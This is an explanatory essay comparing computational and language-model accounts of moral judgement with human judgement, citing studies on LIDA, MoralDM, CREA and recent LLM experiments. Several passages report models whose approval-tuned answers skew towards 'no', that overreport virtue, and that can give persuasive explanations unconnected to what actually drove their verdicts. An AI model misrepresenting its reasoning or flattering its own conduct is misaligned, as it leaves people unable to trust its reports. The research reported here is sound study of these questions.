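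This is a believable description of giving in to temptation, but a less convincing one of responding to reasons, because the agent overrides the objection without answering it, and the licence is the same as it was ten seconds earlier. Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure may force a decision while objections remain. They also call LIDA morally neutral, since an agent built on it could follow a strong impulse without considering other people's needs.

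Feelings in LIDA help to retrieve memories, influence what gets attention, make some actions more likely, and, up to a point, increase learning. Pity could therefore make a LIDA agent look again at the stranger's car. Wallach and colleagues leave open whether a number that stands for a feeling can do everything a bodily feeling does.

Once the agent has acted, another codelet draws attention to any difference between the result and the agent's prediction, and this strengthens or weakens the agent's tendency to do the same again. Frequent use can also turn a rule into a habit. If the employee has refused often enough, "don't copy software without a licence" will acquire unpleasant associations and stop the proposal from coming up at all.

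Much of this existed only on paper:

| Part | State in 2010 |
|---|---|
| IDA, LIDA's predecessor, which finds new postings for US sailors | Running |
| Learning to recognise things, remember events and perform actions | Designed, at various stages of implementation |
| Learning what to attend to | Planned but not designed |
| Monitoring its own deliberation | Not implemented |
| Language | Postponed until the rest is running |
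| Codelets that pick out morally relevant facts | Still to be designed |
| A model of other people's beliefs and intentions | Missing |

The last two gaps are serious for a moral agent. Without a model of other minds, LIDA cannot tell a deliberate blow from an accidental one. Wallach and colleagues see it as an advantage that designers can keep adding codelets, such as one that responds to distress in a face. But designers would still have to know what to add, as with the inputs to Ana's formula. The paper reports no moral decisions by a running LIDA agent and no comparison with people, so LIDA is best regarded as a detailed hypothesis about how moral decisions are made.

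### MoralDM: when numbers count

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) developed and tested a narrower model in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*. Their program, MoralDM, models how people choose when a case involves a protected value, one they refuse to trade for anything else. In one such case, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in psychological research tended to let the convoy continue to the first camp.

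A language program first turns a simplified English version of the story into logical statements, using a store of 1.2 million facts about everyday things and events. MoralDM then adds up the outcomes. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900. Three rules follow:

- If the case involves no protected value, choose the better outcome.
- If it involves one and the outcomes are close in value, do not violate the protected value.
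- If it involves one but the outcomes differ by an order of magnitude, choose the better outcome.

Two values count as "close" if they differ by at most *k* times the larger, where *k* is a number between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.5, 100 and 60 are close but 100 and 40 are not. Protected values raise *k*, which makes the program less sensitive to quantities. In the famine case, *k* rises from 0 to 1, and Dehghani and colleagues report that MoralDM then treats the outcomes as close and does not divert the convoy.

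The printed formulas do not give this result. The values 900 and −900 differ by 1,800, but even with *k* at 1, the largest difference that counts as close is 900. The program presumably does something the printed formulas leave out.

Besides applying these rules, MoralDM compares each new case with every case it has already solved. It looks for cases with a similar structure of causes and choices and adopts the decision that most of them support. It could settle the famine case by analogy with one about moving road-safety money from an area where it saves 50 lives to one where it would save 200. If the rules and the analogies disagree, MoralDM follows the rules. If only one of them produces an answer, it uses that answer.

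Dehghani and colleagues first ran the program on eight scenarios from two psychological studies, and in all eight it chose the option that participants favoured. However, they had picked scenarios in which people choose the option with the worse total outcome, so a program that always chose that option would also have matched participants in all eight.

The second test used all 12 scenarios from one of those studies, so the two tests overlap. MoralDM matched people's judgements in 11 scenarios, as did the analogies alone, while the rules alone matched them in 8. This suggests that remembered cases can help in situations the designer's rules don't cover. For instance, the program had no rule that Israeli land is a protected value for Israelis, but it answered a question about settlements correctly because the case resembled others, such as one about a nature reserve. The researchers had to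 encode 8 of the 12 scenarios by hand, so the language program did only part of its intended work.

A third experiment varied how many solved cases the program could consult. With more cases, the analogies produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer. The share of wrong answers also rose, from 18 to 25 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

These results show only that MoralDM's verdicts matched the majority's on a few unusual dilemmas. All of the scenarios involved protected values, so the tests don't show whether MoralDM weighs outcomes as people do when no such value is at stake. Its switch between rules and outcomes is also fixed in advance. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture based on the dual-process theory of moral decision-making* describes a later model that learns from experience how much weight to give to rules and to costs and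 benefits. Its designers report that a large online experiment on moral learning confirmed the model's predictions.

### Starting from how people think

Bello and Bringsjord (2013) argue in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* that the parts should resemble human ones because a machine making moral judgements needs concepts such as free will, personhood and moral agency, and philosophers have no agreed account of any of them. They see little hope of a machine that always does the right thing and can also explain itself to the people it works with. They suggest instead studying the everyday versions of these concepts and how those depend on the architecture of the human mind.

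Bello and Bringsjord's computational case study concerns people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility, which vary from person to person. They took an existing model of mindreading, the ability to work out what others think, and added constraints from research on psychological distance. According to that research, people think more abstractly about events that seem remote. They hypothesised that mindreading and the organisation of knowledge together explain much of the variation in people's answers. They describe their results as initial, and the study covers only one puzzle about responsibility, so it demonstrates a method more than it supports a general model.

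The argument for everyday concepts is strongest where explanation matters. If a care robot tells a family that it "had no choice", the family will understand this in the ordinary sense, so the robot's designers need to know what that sense is. This doesn't mean the robot should also use everyday concepts to make decisions, since they may contain prejudices and confusions.

Other researchers have tested a psychologically detailed model against human data. *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks* (Sun, 2013) reviews models of moral judgement based on CLARION, another cognitive architecture. *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) compares a model based on people's motives with one that treats moral judgement as a conflict between emotion and reason, and reports that the motivational model accounted for human judgements more accurately in simulations. Wallach's argument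 needs comparisons like this because he did not show that a fuller model predicts people better than a simple one. But a more detailed model can often fit existing data more easily, so successful predictions about new cases would be more convincing.

A lifelike model may also have to reproduce moral failure. Watts (2024), in *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue*, points out that many people who fail to help a stranger in trouble had believed that they would. He proposes modelling this gap with Philip Barnard's architecture, Interacting Cognitive Subsystems. Two of its nine subsystems are central, one intuitive and embodied and the other conceptual, and Watts suggests that poor coordination between them lets people's behaviour depart from their values. Researchers have so far implemented only parts of the architecture.

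The gap between judgement and action makes it harder to compare a model with people. Ana might sincerely say that she would stop for the stranger and then drive past him, so a model that matched her answers would not match her conduct.

### Twenty steps and five language models

Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, built an advisor called CREA from large language models instead of separate modules for perception and memory. CREA follows a procedure called cognitive–reflective equilibration, which draws on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget and the philosopher John Rawls. Piaget thought that people reorganise their ideas when experience conflicts with them. Rawls proposed that people justify moral views by adjusting their particular judgements and general principles until the two support each other, a state he called reflective equilibrium.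 *Computational ethics* (2022) had already proposed a computational version of Rawls's method.

Suppose Ana typed in her dilemma. CREA would form an intuitive judgement, perhaps that she should keep her promise, and check it against relevant ethical principles. If it found no conflict, it would go straight to a final review, using only nine of its twenty steps. If a duty to help strangers conflicted with the promise, it would explore alternatives, generate counterarguments and score the considerations for and against each possible judgement. If the support for one judgement exceeded the opposition by a preset margin, CREA would adopt it. Otherwise, it would go through another round of adjustment.

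The scoring step is not far from Ana's original formula, except that language models find the considerations and supply the numbers.

CREA is a working system that uses five commercial language models from different companies. It can draw on a library of ethical principles and an archive of its own earlier deliberations, but Kim and Ahn don't regard this as moral learning. The models aren't retrained, and material from each source appeared in only about one step per run.

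The evaluation covered four versions of CREA, each run 500 times. The simplest used a single agent, the next divided the steps among several agents, the third used several language models, and the last added the library and archive. Spreading the reflective reasoning across several models was associated with higher scores for justification and for agreement with ethical norms. But CREA's own models did the scoring. If those models tend to give higher scores to long, balanced arguments, a version that produces more of them will score higher whether or not its advice is better.

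Human ratings come from an earlier test, in which single models carried out the twenty steps on twenty dilemmas. The models rated the quality of the steps at 4.25 out of 5 on average. Five human experts, from fields including medicine, law and clinical psychology, read 25 of the runs and found the advice fairly acceptable, giving both the steps and the final judgements an average of 3.85. The test didn't compare the results with direct answers from the same models, so it can't show that the twenty steps improved anything.

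Experts can rate a judgement as acceptable even if they would have reached a different one themselves, so their scores do not measure verdict match. Kim and Ahn do not claim a process match. By "cognitively grounded" they mean that the procedure comes from theories of human reasoning, and they say that the system's processing need not resemble human thought. They leave the hypothesis that CREA could help people judge better to future user studies.

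### The price of a fuller model

Each part that brings a model closer to a whole mind can also introduce errors. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that faults in a robot's perception or reasoning could make it behave unethically by giving its ethical reasoner incorrect inputs. If a good decision requires six parts to work, and each works 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, the robot will decide well only about 74 per cent of the time. A simple formula avoids most of these errors only because a person has already interpreted the situation and supplied the inputs.

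A fuller model is also harder to fit. A weighted sum of five features has five weights, and a few hundred choices are enough to estimate them reasonably well. A LIDA agent would have a strength for every node, link, codelet and stored action, plus timers and decay rates, and many combinations of these could produce the same few hundred verdicts. Cousins and colleagues found that models describing different processes can predict nearly the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts of the same kind might not help much.

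Faults also become harder to locate. If a LIDA agent copies the software, the rule against stealing may not have come to mind, the objection may have been too weak, or the timer may have been too short. Distinguishing these requires evidence about the process, such as which thoughts occurred to people and how long they hesitated. Here a detailed model has an advantage over a weighted sum, which makes no predictions about the process. LIDA implies, for example, that people will deliberate less about a type of case as it becomes familiar, even if their verdict stays the same. Separate parts can also make testing easier, as when Dehghani and colleagues scored MoralDM's rules and analogies individually.

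A fuller model is also harder to inspect. MedEthEx's rule fits into one sentence, whereas a LIDA agent that deliberated for 30 seconds at a human pace would leave a record of 150 to 300 cycles. CREA's record is easier to follow because it is in ordinary language, but the stated reasons may not have affected the scores. An inspector could delete a reason and run the case again to see whether the answer changes. But with up to twenty steps and five models, a change might have several causes, including that language models can answer the same dilemma differently each time.

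## What large language models add to the comparison

A large language model can read Ana's case in plain English, without the four numbers that her formula needs. Language models are also much more complex. Llama 3.1 70b, which is small by current standards, has about 70 billion adjustable numbers, whereas the weighted sum for Rosa's kidney patients has five. If artificial moral agents fall short of human judgement because they are too simple, language models should come much closer to human judgement.

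Language models differ from weighted sums in more than complexity, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of complexity. An LLM first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Its developers then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. This extra training may be the cause when its verdicts differ from people's, and when they agree, the original text may already have contained the answers.

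### High scores on familiar cases

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements to answer a short description of an act with a verdict such as "it's wrong". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) summarises later results. Delphi did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and adjusted its verdicts to context, but it also reproduced biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Its designers recommended combining such models with systems that state moral theories explicitly.

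Dillion and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings closely matched people's, even though the model lacked Delphi's special training. They tested it on 464 scenarios from psychological studies, with wrongs ranging from yelling at a server to injuring someone. Its ratings correlated at .95 with people's average ratings, and many readers took this as a sign that language models could replace some participants in psychological research.

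Larger models seem to match human preferences better, up to a point. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. Proprietary models, and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to human preferences, for instance in favouring humans over animals. But newer versions of a model were not always closer than earlier ones.

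More recent models also agree with people often. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the majority of human annotators in 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of cases, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1 per cent of the time. Agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Given their rate of agreement with one another, annotators would match a large majority vote about 88 per cent of the time if they all agreed on most cases and split evenly on the rest, and up to about 94 per cent if they disagreed equally rarely on every case. The models' scores are therefore good, but at the bottom of the range for an ordinary person.

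The annotators and models also recorded which moral considerations supported each verdict, and they differed more on these than on the verdicts themselves. The researchers argue that noise alone can't explain the differences. A model can evidently match people's verdicts while giving different reasons for them.

### How a correlation of .95 can hide mistakes

A model gets most of the way to a high correlation just by telling good acts from bad ones. Suppose that half of the 464 scenarios describe good acts, which people rate +3, and half describe bad acts, which they rate −3. A model gives exactly the same ratings except that it reverses 12 of them, six of each kind. With *e* for the share of reversed ratings, the correlation is

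*r* = 1 − 2*e* = 1 − 2 × 12/464 ≈ .95

All 12 could be cases in which one unusual detail changes everything, and the correlation would not reveal it.

Schröder and colleagues tested such cases. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the sentence looked almost the same but meant something different. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. Some of the average ratings were:

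| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Tried to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Tried to find the key of an expensive briefcase | −0.47 | 3.74 |
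| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Set traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to .46 for GPT-3.5, .53 for GPT-4o-mini and .64 for Llama 3.1 70b. The fourth model, Centaur, is a version of Llama further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its correlation was .61, no better than Llama's. Rewording changed people's average rating of an act by 2.20 points, but changed GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42.

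Some of the new sentences are bizarre (in one, someone closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in), and people disagreed about them more. But with nearly 200 raters for each version, the averages should be accurate to within a few tenths of a point, so this disagreement can't account for the gap. People sometimes misread the sentences too. They gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection.

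The age of the models matters more, because all of them date from 2024 or earlier except Centaur, which is built on a 2024 model. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini could match people on familiar scenarios without responding to the reasons in them, but a model from 2026 might not make the same errors, such as confusing "shaving" with "shaming".

The models' answers also varied far less than people's. People's ratings of the man who shamed the elder had a standard deviation of 1.80, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini's ten answers. Running the model many times would therefore not reproduce the range of opinion in a population.

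### Cases the model has read before

Published scenarios may appear in a model's training text, perhaps with their ratings or a discussion of them. The model can then repeat those answers from memory. Suppose a model matches people's verdicts on 80 per cent of new cases and on every case it has memorised. If it has memorised half of the test cases, it will score 90 per cent. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because most developers don't publish their training text.

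Schröder and colleagues argue that a language model generalises to scenarios that aren't in its training text if their wording resembles that text. They argue that nothing guarantees it will generalise to the same meaning in unfamiliar words. "Shame him" and "shave him" differ by only one letter, so a model that relies on the wording will condemn both. Their results fit this explanation, though not perfectly. Even GPT-4o-mini rated killing rats more than two points better than killing stray cats, although the wording is similar.

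In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared published cases with new ones. Six models and members of the public read each case, listed its morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers. On 12 published cases, no model did worse than the public at any of these tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

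For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished stories that contained irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at picking out the relevant features of these stories, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance changed the most between the two experiments. By the logistic formula, judges would prefer its list of features to the public's about 53 per cent of the time for published cases and 41 per cent for new ones.

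These new stories were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so the experiment can't separate the effect of memorised cases from that of distraction. The researchers also selected the best human answer to each case, so the human standard was high in both experiments. Still, language models were supposed to help by accepting cases written as untidy prose. They can do this, but some were worse than people at finding what mattered in a case.

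### Answers that depend on how one asks

People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that they cause by acting. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that this omission bias is much stronger in language models. Their first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

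In one of the conflicts, you hate your job but it helps a lot of people. People chose the altruistic option in such cases about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before. Anyone who tested only the second kind of case would conclude that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

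The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Ana might get a "no" both when she asks "Should I stop?" and when she asks "Should I drive on?" With everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed even when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences do not stand.

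In a final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without this tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, the third version. Since all three are versions of one model, complexity is unlikely to explain the difference. The more likely cause is training a model to give answers that its company and users approve of. A simpler network trained in the same way might acquire the same biases.

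Newer models may avoid the problem when they reason before answering. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separately estimates several kinds of bias, with 0 meaning none. For Claude Opus 5, one estimate was −0.321 with reasoning switched off, and its uncertainty range was far from zero. At the maximum reasoning setting, the estimate was 0.023 and the range included zero. One of GPT-5.5's estimates similarly fell from 0.102 without reasoning to 0.028 at a high setting. The 2025 figures may therefore not describe current models that reason.

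### Responding to changes in a case

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, tested ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that earlier studies had put to 1,675 Iranian bilinguals. Both models favoured the best outcome in some scenarios and a moral rule in others, so neither was following a single fixed theory. This variation alone does not show that their answers change between scenarios in the way people's do.

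Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this by changing one consideration at a time in dilemmas where one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers stated the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, with different phrasings and both orders of the options.

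Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers shifted in the same direction by similar amounts: 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for the stated benefit. Most of the models responded most strongly to the stated benefit, which affected people least.

The researchers then checked whether each model's verdict shifted on the same dilemmas as people's did. The first column of figures shows how often the model and the survey fell into the same category on the original cases (break the rule, keep it, or undecided). The others show rank correlations between the model's shifts and people's:

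| Model | Agreement on original cases | Benefit | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .65 | .40 | .50 | .28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .60 | .34 | .41 | .32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .50 | .40 | .20 | .09 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | .35 | .52 | .61 | .18 |

OpenHermes, a small model with about seven billion parameters, agreed with people least on the original cases, but its judgements shifted most like theirs under two of the three changes. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on a set of cases doesn't imply a similar response when the cases change. Their evidence is only suggestive. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about .45 before we can be reasonably confident that it isn't zero. Most of these correlations are lower, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger survey.

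Developers' choices also affect how much context changes a model's judgements. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. The researchers could raise or lower this sensitivity by altering a model's internal activity as it processed a case.

### Judging a person by two acts

People usually know more than one thing about a person they judge. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's judgement of someone who did two things follows from its judgements of each act. They tested ten models from nine companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, first when each person had done one act and then when each had done two. The researchers used 29,134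 of these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players based on whom they beat.

If a model judged people by adding up their acts, the sum of its ratings for two acts would predict its rating of a person who did both. On average, this sum explained 73 per cent of the variation in the combined ratings, so on this task some of the most complex models available behaved largely like Jeremy or the table for Rosa's patients.

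The exceptions involve extreme acts. Every model rated a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the sums were nearly equal. In chess, a 35-point lead means winning about 55 per cent of the time. The models also rated an extreme wrong plus a minor virtue below two minor wrongs. This partly resembles human judgement, since psychologists have found that people give extra weight to extreme behaviour. But they have also found that when someone has done both good and bad things, the worst act counts most and good acts only partly make up for it.

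Zhang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge five of the comparisons between an extreme virtue and two minor ones. The people were divided, but all ten models favoured the same side. Comparing several models' answers would therefore not have revealed that the question was controversial.

### Whether the values have an order

Choices are transitive if, for example, someone who judges cruelty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, also judges cruelty worse than disloyalty. Judging disloyalty worse than cruelty would make these choices circular, and no scale of wrongness could produce them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Each model compared violations of seven moral principles in pairs, at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which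 gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking agreed with the model's more probable choice in every pair, which was the loosest test. This is far better than chance, because seven principles make 21 pairs and coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But only eight sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. The rankings were also unstable, since presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking or made it inconsistent in 26 of 30 comparisons.

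Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two at the ends. A small invented example shows how an average can create an order:

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
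|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty worse than unfairness | .90 | .40 | .65 |
| Unfairness worse than disloyalty | .80 | .40 | .60 |
| Cruelty worse than disloyalty | .40 | .90 | .65 |

The model's judgements form a cycle in each set, and the two cycles run in opposite directions, but the averages rank cruelty first, unfairness second and disloyalty third. Researchers who saw only the last column would credit the model with a sensible ranking that it did not follow in either set.

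All five models ran without reasoning, and the researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the answer's first word. A model that reasons first might be more consistent. People's moral choices can also depend on order, though the earlier study found them to be transitive.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

Ana may believe that she ought to stop, expect most drivers to go past, and then drive past too. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates these three judgements in language models. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime, and the culprit ranges from a stranger to a relative of the witness. Six models judged whether it is right to report the crime and whether people do report it, and also answered the question "Do you report it?" The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

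All six models nearly always answered that reporting was right, with median rates above 90 per cent. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. When the culprit was a best friend burgling a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him is right but that loyalty stops people from doing so. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers close to those about what is right.

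The models therefore had information about how relationships affect people's conduct but did not use it in their own choices. The researchers suspect that the usual training for good behaviour favours stated norms. The models' predictions still need checking, because four people annotated only 80 of the cases, which is too few to establish how often witnesses really report. The models also have no best friend to lose, so "Do you report it?" is a different question for them than for a person.

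Models may also differ from people in the motives they attribute to others. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) argues that this can happen even when their verdicts are similar. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that people judge an act partly by what they think the agent wanted, so a model that attributes kinder motives than people do would probably misjudge acts when spite is the main reason to condemn them.

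The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which researchers tested in October 2026 for *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026). The title states the main finding. Three of the four answered without reasoning first, and Opus used a low-effort setting, so the study did not test the models with their most extensive reasoning.

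### The moral Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner could tell its written answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version in 2000, in which the questioner talks to a person and a machine only about morality. The machine passes if the questioner cannot identify it more often than chance. Since this favours machines that talk well, they also described a comparative version. A judge reads what a person and a machine each did, without knowing which is which, and says who acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than they pick the person.

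Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a modified Turing test in which participants compared GPT-4's evaluations of moral cases with evaluations written by people. Schröder and colleagues report that participants found GPT-4's answers more rational, trustworthy and intelligent, but could recognise them because they showed less emotional engagement. GPT-4 thus failed Turing's version, though not because its answers were worse. A machine fails that version whenever judges can identify it, even if they do so because its answers are noticeably better.

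A model's answers can also match published psychology findings more closely than they match the answers of a particular group of people. In the experiment for *A moral Turing test*, 30 people and two old versions of GPT-3.5 answered dilemmas from Greene's scanning study. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), a preprint about the same experiment, reports that one of the models approved of impersonal harms significantly more often than personal ones, in line with Greene's famous result, while the 30 people showed no significant difference. The sample was small, but the model may have learned the published finding along with the dilemmas.

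Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against the moral Turing test in 2016. They thought any test based on imitation rewards deception, because a machine can pass by producing the right impression. They also thought such a test tolerates poor reasoning and doesn't reward a machine for doing better than people. Instead, they proposed verification, which requires designers to build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and to show that this reasoning reliably determines what the systems do.

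Language models make their objection more pressing because they easily write persuasive explanations. In one of Wasson and colleagues' sets, reversing the order of each pair moved physical harm from the top of Grok's ranking to second from the bottom. A judge who read a fluent defence of either ranking could not have told that the order of the options had produced that ranking.

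## Whether matching human verdicts is enough, and whether it is the right aim

Even if engineers fixed these faults and a program agreed with people about every moral case it was given, philosophers would still disagree about whether it was making moral judgements or only producing the same outputs as people who do. They would also disagree about whether agreement with people is a sensible goal, since people share biases and often disagree with one another.

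### Mindless morality

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan describe a very simple self-driving car. When it can't avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, on the grounds that this will maximise total happiness and that maximising happiness is right. They regard this as a crude but explicit utilitarian judgement.

A second car's manufacturer might pay the same compensation for every pedestrian the car hits, and program it to minimise the total. This car would count the same pedestrians as the first and swerve the same way. The first car's programmer may have written the comment "maximising happiness is right" in the code, but deleting it would not change where the car goes. It is hard to say what makes the first car's output a moral judgement and the second's accounting.

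Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offered a way to discuss such machines without settling this. Their argument, from 2004, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we choose to observe.
2. At a suitable level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can revise the rules by which it changes.
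3. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.
4. Some programs meet these conditions, so some programs are moral agents.

Neither car qualifies, because neither learns, but a car that revised its own rules after each trip might. Floridi and Sanders called this "mind-less morality", since none of the conditions requires thoughts or feelings. They also separated accountability from responsibility. An agent that is the source of a harm is accountable for it, but is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Engineers could therefore modify or delete an accountable machine without blaming it.

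Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. That counts against using the ability to change state as a test on its own, but a tornado doesn't revise its rules, so it fails the full set of conditions. Her more serious objection is that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame, so nobody can do the first and postpone the second.

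The level of abstraction also has to suit the question. An accident investigator can ignore a car's inner workings while tracing who or what caused a death. But the question of whether the car made a judgement concerns something that Floridi and Sanders' level leaves out.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is that nobody can codify morality, the claim that McDowell defended. The other would apply even to a weapon that chose as well as the best soldier:

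1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some fact to count in favour of the act, or at least find that the fact strikes it as important.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. So a machine that decides to kill does not do so for the right reasons.

They support the first premise with the examples of two soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group, but obeys every rule about whom he may attack. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about deploying either man, even if he attacked only legitimate targets.

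Some of this unease has a simpler explanation, which is that the racist would probably kill civilians too if he thought he could get away with it. He also has a bad reason, whereas a machine on this account has none. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but people may again be worrying about what he will do when nobody is watching. If we assume he would behave perfectly in every situation, the unease probably shrinks, though it may not disappear.

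Purves and colleagues accept that considerations such as sparing civilians can outweigh their objection. They imagine a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They grant that it would still be better at sparing civilians.

The third premise depends on what it takes to treat a fact as a reason. If it is enough that the agent would have acted differently without that fact, then the compensation car treats the pedestrians' lives as a reason, since removing two people from one lane can change its course. A wider set of tests distinguishes the cars. For example, if a court ruled that victims without relatives were owed nothing, the compensation car would start steering towards them, but the other car would not.

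AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* sets a higher standard, though still without mentioning feelings. It takes moral judgements to be about what is right or good in a sense that can't be reduced to anything else. By that standard, Jeremy's totals are judgements about pleasure, and would become judgements about what is right only if the program could also assess whether pleasure is what matters.

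### Whether judging requires feeling

Véliz thinks that something would be missing even from a machine that passed all these tests. She borrows the idea of a zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it means a being physically identical to a person that behaves in the same way but has no experiences. Her argument has three premises:

1. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that can feel can value things.
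3. Zombies and algorithms feel nothing.

So neither acts for moral reasons, and Véliz concludes that neither is a moral agent. She writes that for an AI that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

A philosophical zombie has a brain that works exactly like ours but has no conscious experience. It would give the same verdicts as a person, by a process that no scientist could measure as different. If you told it that it was standing on your foot and hurting you, it would step back. Véliz doubts that it would be responding to the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain. If she is right, no evidence about a machine's verdicts, its process or how its responses change could show that it makes moral judgements.

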